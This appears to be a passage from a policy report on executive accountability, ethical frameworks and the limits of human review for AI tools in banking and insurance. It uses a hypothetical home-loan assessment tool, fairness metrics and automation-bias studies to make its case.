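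Neither regime names AI. The closest provision is a British rule on algorithmic trading, which requires firms to certify annually the people who approve a trading algorithm, approve a significant change to it or monitor it. No similar rule covers a language model that drafts credit assessments. The trading rule could be a useful template for one, because it ties a named person to each significant change as well as to the launch.

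### A supplier's update to the loan tool

Suppose a bank buys a tool that drafts home loan assessments. In March the supplier replaces the language model inside it. The new model often leaves out buy-now-pay-later debts that the old one listed, so applicants look safer than they are. Credit officers read every draft. In July an analyst notices that unusually many new borrowers have already missed repayments. By then the bank has approved 6,000 loans with the updated tool, and 300 of the drafts left out a debt.

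At least four executives had a part in this. The technology chief owned the model, the head of home lending the process, the chief operating officer the supplier contract, and the chief risk officer the rules for approving and monitoring models. Each has a fairly good excuse. Nobody told the technology chief about the update. The head of home lending had a qualified officer on every file. The chief operating officer signed the supplier's standard terms, and no colleague had asked for a clause on model changes. The risk team had approved the old version of the tool.

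Because the four held different responsibilities, a regulator would judge each of them separately, starting from their accountability statements. If the head of lending's statement covers home lending from application to approval, that executive probably has the most to explain, having been responsible for the bank's loans and presumably able to stop using the tool. The operating chief might have had a better chance of preventing the problem, though, since a notice clause would have warned everyone else.

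The supplier has no duties under the FAR. The bank might be able to sue it for breach of contract, but only if the contract covered changes to the model.

The Act's four reasonable steps would leave records like these:

| Reasonable step | A record that would help | A record that would help much less |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and controls | A contract clause requiring 30 days' notice of model changes, and the name of the manager who receives the notices | An AI policy stating that the bank manages its suppliers carefully |
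| Safeguards on delegation | A memo asking a lending manager to watch the tool, with the power to pause it | An organisation chart |
| Finding and fixing problems | A weekly comparison of debts in the drafts with debts in credit reports, and a limit that triggers a pause | An email address where officers can report concerns |
| Acting on suspected breaches | Dated decisions to stop the tool, recheck the 6,000 loans and inform the regulators | Minutes in which a committee "noted" the problem |

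The dates on these records would matter as much as their content. A memo from February, before the update, shows what the executive did to prevent the fault, while one from August mostly shows how the bank's lawyers defended it afterward.

A large supplier may refuse a small bank's request for a notice clause. The head of lending could then rely on the weekly comparison, which would have caught the missing debts without any notice. If the bank couldn't run that comparison, the reasonable step might be not to use the tool for home loans. CPS 230 would also be relevant because, as Smith told auditors in 2025, it requires strong contract management and robust monitoring of suppliers.

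An obvious risk is that executives will collect documents and change nothing. The weekly comparison is useful only if someone reads it, and a regulator who sees 20 weekly reports with the same alarming figure and no response would have a stronger case than if the bank had never produced them. Not asking for the figure would still be a poor strategy, though it may tempt a cautious executive, because the Act expects procedures for finding problems as well as fixing them.

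### What boards have to do

Directors are accountable persons too. They don't run the loan tool, so they answer for how well they direct and question the people who do. In its April letter, APRA asks them to provide effective challenge, which depends on their knowledge, independence and standing. American bank regulators used the same phrase in 2011 guidance on models, and said effective challenge depends on competence, incentives and influence.

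In June, say, the board of the same bank receives a paper reporting that the tool has cut the time per application by 40% and that officers change only 1% of its drafts. A well-informed director would ask what the override rate was before March, whether the supplier has changed anything since the launch, and how loans assessed with the tool are performing against those assessed without it. A director who knows little about AI may instead take both figures as good news. Asking these questions requires knowing what can go wrong once a tool is in use, but not how a language model works.

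A board's independence depends partly on where it gets its information. APRA found boards relying on vendors' presentations, and a vendor is unlikely to volunteer that its new model misses debts. Rockman and colleagues similarly advise managers to treat AI's risks as seriously as its benefits when they brief the board.

If the director asks about the update and management promises an answer at a later meeting, the tool will keep drafting assessments in the meantime. For the challenge to be effective, the board has to be willing to use its standing to insist on an interim measure, such as having officers list debts by hand until the answer arrives.

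APRA finalised a new governance standard, CPS 510, on 26 November 2026. According to APRA's *Changes to governance* (2026), it strengthens governance requirements while making them less prescriptive, and lets boards delegate more. It takes effect on 1 January 2028. Until then, banks and insurers remain under the existing CPS 510, *Prudential Standard CPS 510 Governance* (2023), which is intended to ensure a competent board capable of reasonable and impartial judgement.

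In the *Governance Review Consultation Paper* (2026), which accompanied the June draft, APRA said the changes responded to boards' complaints that compliance matters took up too much of their time. The draft would let boards delegate more of this work to committees and senior managers, within documented limits and with monitoring, so that they could concentrate on strategy, risk and challenge. Boards would remain ultimately accountable.

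The draft also required each board to record the skills it needs in a matrix with clear assessment criteria, and to deal with any gaps. Boards would review their performance every year, and the largest firms would bring in an outside expert every three years. Senior managers would have to meet explicit requirements on the quality, timeliness and usefulness of what they tell the board. These reporting requirements could matter most for the loan tool, because the June board paper was accurate but left out the update.

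In *APRA moves forward with major governance reforms*, Plunket called the draft a major shift, though it was milder than APRA's 2025 proposals. Plunket works for the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), whose members would have to comply. The AICD welcomed the fact that APRA had backed away from some of the more prescriptive ideas.

The link to AI is fairly loose. In the June paper, APRA said that AI, cyber risk and geopolitical disruption test governance, and that firms should be equipped to oversee the safe and accountable use of AI. But the skills matrix it described was general, and its November announcement doesn't mention AI. The new standard doesn't require an AI expert on every board. Still, a board that relies heavily on AI and leaves it out of its matrix would have trouble explaining how it meets the April letter.

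Wider delegation could strengthen or weaken oversight. A risk committee with two technically experienced members may question the loan tool better than a full board that spends ten minutes on it. But a board could also leave AI to managers as another compliance matter and not hear about the loan tool until borrowers default.

### Blaming people for what they can't control

Named accountability can make someone answer for a system they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". She argues that the person nearest an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, protecting the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected.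 Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice for the situation they suddenly faced.

The credit officer is the person in a bank closest to the system. Because she signed the loans, she could easily be blamed for not noticing the missing debts, even if the bank gave her only the draft to read. The FAR helps somewhat by making the bank also consider the role of the executives who chose the tool and decided what she would see, but it doesn't stop the bank from disciplining her.

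The objection also applies to the executives. The head of lending can't inspect the supplier's model, and in the case above, nobody told the bank that the model had changed. Holding the head of lending responsible for everything the model does would repeat the pilots' problem.

Defenders of personal liability can fairly reply that the law requires executives to take reasonable steps, not to control every output, and that the executive did control whether the bank used the tool. An executive who could lose a bonus or a career has a reason to refuse a system they can't supervise, or to insist on a notice clause before signing. Fining only the bank gives them less reason, because shareholders pay the fine.

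Naming an accountable executive is less effective if that executive cannot refuse to use an AI tool. If the chief executive has already promised investors that AI will halve the cost of lending, for example, the head of lending may be able to refuse only in theory. The regulators' draft guidance says accountability statements must reflect how accountability works in practice, so the head of lending would have grounds to ask for the authority to suspend the tool or for someone else to be named on the statement.

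Career pressure can push executives the opposite way. *Who is accountable when your AI agent gets it wrong?* (Libatique, 2026) reports a survey of 250 Australian finance leaders whose organisations had used or considered AI agents. In the survey, 88% felt moderate or significant career pressure to show a return on the investment, and only 12% said their organisation put governance ahead of speed. When asked who would be accountable for a serious error by an agent, 18% said that it was unclear or that nobody would be. Avalara, which sells tax and compliance technology, commissioned the survey, and it covered many organisations outside the FAR, so the figures may not describe banks. The career pressure still seems believable. An executive who thinks there is a 1% chance of losing a $200,000 deferred bonus faces an expected loss of $2,000, which is small compared with what a successful launch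 might be worth. Disqualification would be a much greater loss, but it will deter executives only if they believe that regulators will use it.

There is little case law, and no published case under either regime appears to have tested an executive's oversight of AI. Under the earlier Australian regime, APRA investigated Westpac over failures connected with money-laundering controls and closed the investigation in 2021 without taking action against any executive.

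The nearest precedent is a British case about an ordinary IT system. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new platform, which left many of them unable to use their accounts properly for weeks. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, who had been TSB's chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its main IT supplier properly, and hadn't obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

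The PRA looked at what Abarca had asked the supplier and whether he should have accepted the answers. It didn't expect him to have written or inspected the supplier's software. The same approach would suit the loan tool, where a regulator could ask the operating chief for the contract and the head of lending for the weekly comparison. The case is weaker evidence that liability deters anyone, because the fine came five years after the failure, it was small for a senior banker, and Abarca was the only executive the regulators fined over it. A critic could call him a crumple zone who took the blame for the whole management team, though the PRA could answer that supervising the supplier was his job.

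## What ethical frameworks add

An executive can take every reasonable step to keep an AI system accurate, secure and legal, and the system may still treat some customers badly. Ethical frameworks are meant to address this. In 2025, Smith encouraged Australian firms to build strong frameworks but didn't describe what they should contain. Judging by what supervisors in Singapore and the EU ask for, a working framework needs not only stated principles but also a person or body that applies them to particular uses of AI, and a way to stop or change a use that breaches them.

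### Lawful, accurate and profitable

Suppose a bank builds a model to decide which customers to offer a personal loan at 18% interest. The model learns that people are most likely to accept when their account is nearly empty a few days before payday, so it sends the offers then. Its predictions are good, everyone who accepts passes the affordability check, defaults stay low enough for a healthy profit, and the bank's lawyers find no breach. A risk function that checks only accuracy, losses and compliance would have no reason to object, but someone applying a principle such as "we don't seek out customers because they are short of money" would, and could make the bank exclude these customers or drop the campaign.

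*AI Risk Management in the Financial Services Sector* (2026), a report by Australia's Actuaries Institute and the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, makes a similar point about targeted marketing. Firms often consider it harmless because customers can ignore an advertisement, but it can end up aiming credit at vulnerable people.

In finance, little separates unfair conduct from unlawful conduct. A court might well find that the loan campaign broke an Australian licensee's duty to provide its services fairly. But it would probably rule years after the customers took the loans, whereas an ethics committee can act before the first offer goes out.

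A firm doesn't necessarily need a separate ethics department. The two institutes prefer that existing teams manage AI risks, so that compliance staff handle a discriminatory price as they would any other conduct problem. That keeps the work with people who know the business. But compliance staff usually check whether a use breaks a rule, so they would need the ethical principles in writing and permission to object to uses that are legal.

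### Singapore's FEAT principles

MAS published its principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, known as FEAT, in November 2018. They cover AI and data analytics, which at the time mostly meant predictive models. FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a report from an international programme on financial inclusion, reprints all 14. In short, they ask for:

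- Fairness: decisions don't systematically disadvantage people or groups without justification. The firm can justify any personal attributes it uses, and it regularly reviews data, models and decisions for accuracy and unintended bias.
- Ethics: the use fits the firm's own ethical standards, and the firm holds AI-driven decisions to at least the standards it applies to human ones.
- Accountability: an appropriate internal authority approves the use, the firm answers for models it buys as well as those it builds, and the board knows about them. Customers can ask about a decision, appeal against it and have it reviewed in the light of new information.
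- Transparency: the firm discloses that it uses AI and, on request, explains what data it used and how the data affected the decision.

A risk manager would find most of this familiar. The comparison with human decisions is more distinctive and gives a useful test. If a bank wouldn't let a salesperson call customers because their accounts were empty, its model shouldn't select them for that reason either. The test fails where staff already behave badly, since a model that copies them passes. Asking a firm to meet its own ethical standards is weaker still, because a firm with low standards can easily meet them.

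The internal authority applies the principles. It can presumably refuse approval, but the principles don't specify who can stop a system after launch. MAS didn't intend them to be prescriptive, according to the news site OpenGov Asia.

### How Veritas tried to measure fairness

The fairness principles are hard to apply because someone has to decide when a disadvantage is systematic and what would justify it. MAS therefore brought together the Veritas consortium, a group of more than 25 banks, insurers and AI firms, to work out how to apply them. *Monetary Authority of Singapore*, an account by Gradient Institute, an Australian research body that took part, describes how the core team spent 2020 on a method for assessing fairness and tried it on credit scoring and marketing.

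Theng's *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics* outlines the method's five steps. The firm describes what the system is for and whom it could harm, checks the data and model for unintended bias, measures whether the system puts any group at a disadvantage, justifies the personal attributes it uses, and reviews its monitoring plans. HSBC applied the method to a simulated system for marketing loans. The exercise showed that a bank could carry out the steps, but it did not show what the bank would do if the results threatened a profitable product.

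By February 2022 the consortium had published five white papers, a checklist for all of FEAT and an open-source toolkit, according to MAS's announcement on Mondo Visione. Such software can calculate many measures of fairness, but FEAT doesn't specify which one a firm should use. Gradient Institute argues that choosing one requires an ethical judgement.

### When two measures of fairness conflict

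Suppose 100 long-settled residents and 100 recent migrants apply to a bank for loans. Of these, 80 residents and 60 migrants would repay, and the rest would default. (Real default rates are far lower, but these numbers make the arithmetic easier.) In both groups, the bank's model refuses 10% of the people who would repay and approves 10% of those who would default.

| | Residents | Migrants |
|---|---|---|
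| Would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Of these, approved | 72 | 54 |
| Would default | 20 | 40 |
| Of these, approved | 2 | 4 |
| Total approved | 74 | 58 |

The model is fair if fairness means equal error rates, since an applicant who would repay has a 90% chance of approval in either group. But the bank approves 74% of residents and only 58% of migrants, so the model is unfair if fairness means equal approval rates.

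Even a perfect model wouldn't solve this. It would approve everyone who would repay and nobody else, so the approval rates would be 80% and 60%. In general, suppose a model approves a share *t* of the people who would repay and a share *f* of those who would default, with the same shares in both groups. If a share *p* of a group would repay, the group's approval rate is *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). The gap between the groups is then (*t* − *f*) times the difference in their repayment rates. Here *t* − *f* is 0.8 and the repayment rates differ by 0.2, so the gap is 16 percentage points. The gap closes only if both groups repay equally often or if *t* equals *f*, which means the model approves people who would default at the same rate as people who would repay.

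If the bank raises the migrants' approval rate to 74%, it must approve at least 14 migrants who would default, because only 60 would repay. At best, six more migrants who would repay get a loan, and ten more take on debt they can't repay. If the bank instead lowers the residents' rate to 58%, it must refuse at least 22 residents who would have repaid, up from eight. Either way, the error rates no longer match.

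Which result is fairer depends on things that aren't in the table. If migrants default more often because their jobs are insecure, lending them more may hurt them. If the figures come from years when the bank charged migrants higher rates, the bank helped to cause the difference and has a stronger reason to correct it. The figures are also uncertain, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The law may also rule out some remedies, since a separate cut-off for each ethnic group could itself be discrimination. Within those limits, someone has to decide which result is fairer. *Fairness*, guidance from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, likewise treats the choice between measures as a value judgement that depends on the use.

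### Oversight before deployment

If nobody at the bank discusses which cut-off to use, a developer will probably make the choice for the bank by picking the one that gives the highest profit or the fewest errors overall.

The credit officer can't make the choice later, because a 16-point gap isn't visible in any single file. If she began approving more migrants on her own initiative, she would be applying a policy the bank hadn't adopted, and another officer might do the opposite. A monitor can see the gap but has to know whether it is a fault or intended.

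Human oversight of fairness therefore has to start before deployment. Someone with authority over lending policy needs to choose the fairness measure, record the reasons and decide how large a gap should trigger a review. These decisions affect every later applicant, so they deserve at least as much care as a decision on a single application.

When a language model drafts credit assessments, the choice may lie in an instruction rather than a cut-off. For example, an instruction to treat less than two years in a job as a weakness would count against many recent migrants. The bank could look for such effects by running several hundred old applications through the tool and comparing its recommendations for each group with how the borrowers repaid. It would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

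### EIOPA's Opinion on AI in insurance

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which promotes consistent supervision across the EU, has linked ethics more closely to binding law. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management*, published on 6 August 2025, is addressed to national supervisors and covers insurers and intermediaries such as brokers. It interprets existing requirements and creates no new ones. The most important requirement for fairness is the Insurance Distribution Directive's rule that firms must act honestly, fairly and professionally in their customers' best interests. Solvency II, the main EU law on insurers' soundness, requires effective governance and internal controls, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act covers IT risks.

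The Opinion covers AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. It therefore applies to the storm claims agent but not to pricing in life and health insurance. Oddly, this leaves insurers' most sensitive pricing systems without either the Opinion's guidance or the Act's delayed rules until those rules start in December 2027. EIOPA points out, however, that the underlying insurance laws apply to every AI system.

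An insurer should assess a system's impact and then choose measures in proportion to it. EIOPA counts harm to customers as well as harm to the firm, but APRA has not made clear whether it counts both. Relevant factors include how many customers the system affects, whether they are vulnerable, how autonomous the system is, and whether the law requires the insurance. The storm agent would probably rate high on the first three.

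On fairness, EIOPA expects insurers to train relevant staff in ethics, make reasonable efforts to remove bias from data, monitor outcomes and give customers a way to seek redress. An ordinary complaints process is normally enough for redress. EIOPA also warns about proxies, meaning permitted facts that reveal a characteristic the insurer may not use. In an example from the European Commission, a motor insurer may price by engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but not by the driver's height or weight. This is presumably because engine size affects the risk itself, while height mostly reveals the driver's sex.

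An EIOPA annex describes five measures of fairness, including equal approval rates and equal error rates. EIOPA cautions that some of them can conflict with actuarial fairness, the principle that customers with the same risk should pay the same price, and leaves the choice to the insurer. The annex also suggests recording ethical trade-offs and the reasons for them. Because the annex is only illustrative, an insurer could pick the measure that makes its model look best, but if it recorded its reasons, a supervisor could question them.

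Insurers should also be able to explain their systems' results. They should give supervisors and auditors an account of how the whole system works, and give customers who ask a plain explanation of how AI influenced a decision that materially affects them. EIOPA accepts that a full explanation may be impossible for systems that process text or images, which would include much generative AI. If there is no suitable alternative, insurers can compensate with measures such as better data governance or more human oversight.

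This is a lot to expect of the human overseers. An assessor can check a language model's summary against the engineer's report without knowing how the model works. But if the agent marks a claim as suspicious and nobody can find out why, the assessor has nothing specific to check, and adding more assessors wouldn't help. The insurer would do better to find a system that identifies evidence, such as a photograph taken before the storm.

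The Opinion's passages on human oversight mostly assign responsibilities. The board is responsible for the overall use of AI, compliance and audit staff check that it is legal, the data protection officer checks the handling of personal data, and actuaries control the systems in their own field. Insurers may add an AI officer or committee. They may outsource some oversight work but remain responsible for it. The Opinion does not require a person to decide any claim, even one the insurer refuses.

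In EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers in 25 countries were already using generative AI, though mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. Customer-facing applications made up 36% of the uses, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). On 31 July 2026, EIOPA and its counterparts for banking and securities published a joint position on AI risks, according to Gazeta Ubezpieczeniowa's *Europejscy nadzorcy chcą wspólnego podejścia do ryzyk AI w sektorze finansowym* (2026). EIOPA plans to examine how national supervisors work in this area two years after the Opinion, in August 2027 at the earliest.

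### What firms have in place

There is little evidence on firms' ethical frameworks. The Actuaries Institute and UTS report draws on an August 2025 survey that included 27 senior people in Australian financial services, all from organisations that used AI or planned to. Only seven knew of any AI or data ethics principles at their organisation. Eight knew of a committee that reviewed or approved AI, and six knew of specific redress for AI decisions. Yet 20 of the 27 rated their organisation's management of AI risk as effective.

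The two institutes treat these figures as a rough indication, because the sample is small and leans towards larger organisations. Some firms may also have had principles that the respondent hadn't heard of, but directors and executives who haven't heard of the principles are unlikely to be applying them.

Victor Bajanov, one of the report's lead authors, said in the Actuaries Institute's press release that managing AI risk must be "much more than a tick-box exercise". For customer-facing chatbots, the report recommends talking to customers from different groups. It describes this as often the most important fairness control and the one firms most frequently omit. For example, statistics on completed claims might show that an insurer's chatbot works equally well for everyone, but they would not include people with limited English who gave up halfway through.

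The report also addresses stopping a system, which FEAT left out. In its example of a bank's customer service agent, one executive is accountable for deploying the agent, and a separate person in the second line of defence has the power to challenge it and, if necessary, stop it. However, the report presents its controls as options rather than minimum requirements, so a firm could also treat them as a box-ticking exercise.

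Singapore has gone further in checking what firms do. In 2022 MAS reviewed how selected firms had applied the fairness principles in their policies and uses of AI, according to Waystone's *Regulatory Updates June 2022* (2022). Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* (2024) reports that a later review of banks found good practices, including cross-departmental oversight forums. These forums could well apply ethical principles, but their existence doesn't show that they have changed any AI system.

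### Principles without consequences

A firm risks little by adopting principles if nothing happens when it breaches them. The Veritas fairness assessments were voluntary, and Gradient Institute could only hope that firms would publish some of them. If a bank keeps its assessment private, outsiders can't tell whether it chose a fairness measure carefully or picked one that its model already met. On this view, a framework may even do harm by making a poor system look respectable.

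Supporters can reply that principles often lead to something firmer. Linklaters describes how FEAT led to Veritas, and how a later industry group, MindForge, wrote a handbook for firms to check each use against ethical standards. The handbook accompanies MAS's guidelines on AI risk, which inspectors are likely to ask about. In Europe, a supervisor could rely on the directive behind EIOPA's Opinion to object to an unfair claims system. Written principles can also weaken an executive's defence. If the head of marketing launched the payday loan campaign over an ethics committee's objection, they would find it harder to claim afterwards that nobody had seen the problem.

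The reply is stronger for supervisors' principles than for a firm's own. Progress can also be slow, as almost eight years passed between FEAT and the final MAS guidelines. Inside a firm, much depends on whether the people applying the principles can block a profitable use without damaging their careers. Professional discipline may help. AAE (2025), the association of Europe's actuaries, notes that its members' professional bodies impose codes of conduct and can discipline those who break them. The association has an interest in a larger role for actuaries, but an actuary who could lose a professional qualification has a reason to refuse to sign off an unfair pricing model, and many of the developers who build such models have no such qualification to lose.

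## How human checks weaken

Supervisors who ask for human involvement usually assume the person will notice when the AI is wrong. In experiments, doctors, recruiters and bankers often missed its errors, even when they were qualified, trained and free to disagree. Some also overruled the AI when it was right.

### A thousand claims a day

Suppose a language model drafts decisions on 1,000 insurance claims a day and gets 50 of them wrong. Assessors review every draft before the insurer acts on it. If they catch 60% of the errors, 20 wrong decisions reach customers each day, and if they catch only 20%, 40 do. The insurer's records could look much the same in both cases, because a person has signed every file.

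Assessors can also spoil good drafts, so review reduces errors only if they correct more drafts than they spoil. Say they wrongly change 2% of the 950 correct drafts, or 19 a day. The attentive team then leaves 39 wrong decisions, 20 that it missed and 19 that it introduced, compared with 50 if there were no review. The inattentive team leaves 59, so the insurer would make fewer errors without review.

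### Automation bias

People who rely too much on a machine make two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. A credit officer makes an error of commission when she accepts an income figure in the machine's draft that the payslips contradict. She makes an error of omission when she doesn't look for a debt because the draft doesn't mention one.

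*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a mid-2025 trial in Pakistan that tested how errors in a language model's advice affect doctors' diagnoses. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. The first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The difference was probably larger on the three cases with planted errors, because the second group's other recommendations were sound.

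Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. But the result should worry a bank that relies on a training certificate as proof that its officers will catch errors.

Experience seems to help people resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

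The evidence on omissions comes from a smaller study in the same review, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, they typically found 71% without prompts but only 39% with them. If loan officers behave similarly, they could be less likely to find a debt when a draft omits it than when they have no draft.

Some of this may be ordinary deference to advice. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. People also corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work, in a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A bank should therefore make a draft as easy to reject as to accept.

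### Discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers stop an AI system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and then decide how much of a small loan to pay back. They used the results to train models that predicted who would make a good employee or borrower. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, while the "fair" models used neither characteristic.

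In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of these applicants. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from a fair model and a third had advice from a generic one. Those with the generic model followed its advice as readily as those with the fair model did, despite a warning that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. The people who worked alone tended to prefer women, while those with the generic model discriminated against both women and Italians.

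However, the professionals didn't follow either system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine, rather than automation bias. The professionals resisted good and bad advice about equally, but the bad advice still influenced them. They also overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences, as Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians tended to prefer Italian ones.

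The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) took this to mean that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first point well, but it is weaker evidence about real lending because a wrong choice cost participants a few euros at most and nobody audited their decisions. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI and said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. If bankers generally think this way, a bank's fairness policy could matter more than the individual officer's view of what is fair.

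### Attention when errors are rare

People are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff search bags for weapons. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which a person gains less from checking a better AI system and so makes less effort. In this model, a very good AI with an inattentive reviewer can do worse than a mediocre AI with an alert one. Dell'Acqua tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately.

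Suppose the insurer replaces its model with one that makes 30 errors a day instead of 50. If the assessors still catch 60%, 12 errors a day get through, down from 20. But if months of nearly faultless drafts have made them careless and they now catch 20%, 24 get through, four more than before the upgrade.

If the model makes *E* errors and the assessors catch a share *c* of them, *E*(1 − *c*) errors reach customers. When *c* falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the share that reaches customers doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. The model's errors must therefore fall by half, from 50 to 25, to bring the number that reach customers back to 20.

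If the model improved enough to make only 10 errors a day, customers would be better off than at the start even if the assessors caught none of them. But if a supplier's update suddenly raised that to 50 a day, assessors who had lost the habit of checking might miss 40 or more each day until someone noticed the pattern.

False corrections also matter more as the model improves. An attentive team that reviews 10 wrong drafts and 990 right ones will correct six of the wrong drafts and, at the same 2% rate, introduce errors into about 20 of the right ones. At that point, the insurer should probably ask its assessors to concentrate on claims where a mistake would do serious harm.

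### More drafts than people can read

Generative AI can increase the number of drafts much faster than an insurer can hire people to read them. If ten assessors each spend seven hours a day on review and 1,000 claims arrive daily, they have 4.2 minutes per claim. If a storm triples the number of claims, they have 1.4 minutes. By comparison, doctors in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one AI-drafted medical note, according to *For the record*, a review of research on such tools. Cigna's doctors, who spent 1.2 seconds per request, were an extreme case of the same problem.

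Reviewers who are short of time tend to skip checks. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites an older synthesis of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people were especially likely to accept automated advice without verifying it when their mental workload was high.

Staffing may be moving in the wrong direction. TechSpot reports that the American insurer Lemonade handled about 55% of its claims automatically by the end of 2025, and that employment of US claims adjusters fell 21% between May 2025 and May 2026. These figures don't show that AI caused the fall or that the remaining adjusters are overloaded. But if automation takes the simple claims, the remaining adjusters will handle harder claims on average, and keeping the same target for files per day will in effect increase their workload.

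Some of the best evidence on tired reviewers in finance comes from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI recommends whether to approve each loan and on what terms. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online, usually for about half an hour, and decides. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the AI's recommended terms would have earned. The officers did better than the AI on average, but they added less value at the busiest times of day and on working days around national holidays, when the researchers expected them to be mentally tired.

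### Targets that reward agreement

At the same lender, officers who had fallen behind their colleagues in the number of loans approved also added less value. Chen and colleagues group this pressure with two other conflicts of interest: lending to people from the officer's home town, and relying on sales staff in remote areas whom the officer could rarely visit. With each of the three, the officer's contribution was lower by roughly 0.6 to 1 percentage point of the amount lent. These are correlations, but the company assigned applications to officers at random, so it is harder to argue that some officers got worse applicants.

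The lender's target rewarded approvals, so an officer who needed more of them had a reason to agree and stop asking questions when the AI recommended approval. A target for files completed per hour would give officers a reason to accept recommended refusals too, because accepting a draft is usually quicker than rewriting it.

In July 2024 the lender began to judge its officers explicitly on loan quality too, including how many loans defaulted. After that, conflicts of interest did less damage, but fatigue and distrust of the AI did more. Chen and colleagues suggest that the new policy unintentionally worsened both fatigue and distrust. An officer who fears defaults may well start to second-guess sound recommendations.

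Incentives can also affect what reviewers want to know. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. When explanations showed that the AI had marked down women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they still asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. A bank that makes explanations optional shouldn't assume that its loan officers will look at them.

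### Losing the skill to check

An officer who stops writing credit assessments may gradually lose the ability to judge them. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on a screen while the doctor examines the bowel, but the two main studies disagree.

The first study, which Sánchez reviews, covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The share of examinations in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall.

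The second is a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The seven less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that these doctors had neither gained nor lost skill once the AI was removed.

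The Norwegian trial is the better designed of the two because it followed the same doctors through planned phases. However, several of the less experienced doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase, and the data can't rule out a modest loss of skill. Deskilling is therefore a reasonable worry, but it hasn't been established.

The problem could be worse in lending than in either study, because the doctors kept performing every examination themselves, while a credit officer who reviews drafts may go for years without writing one. New staff may be at greater risk than experienced staff because they might never learn the skill. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research in which people who had fluent AI help with office work felt they understood a great deal but learned the least.

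### Fluent text that hides mistakes

Biro and colleagues studied a task similar to that of an employee who checks AI-written letters to customers. Twenty primary care doctors in the United States reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and four of the drafts contained errors, according to the PC Med Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to fix the error adequately, according to Epocrates, and between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited.

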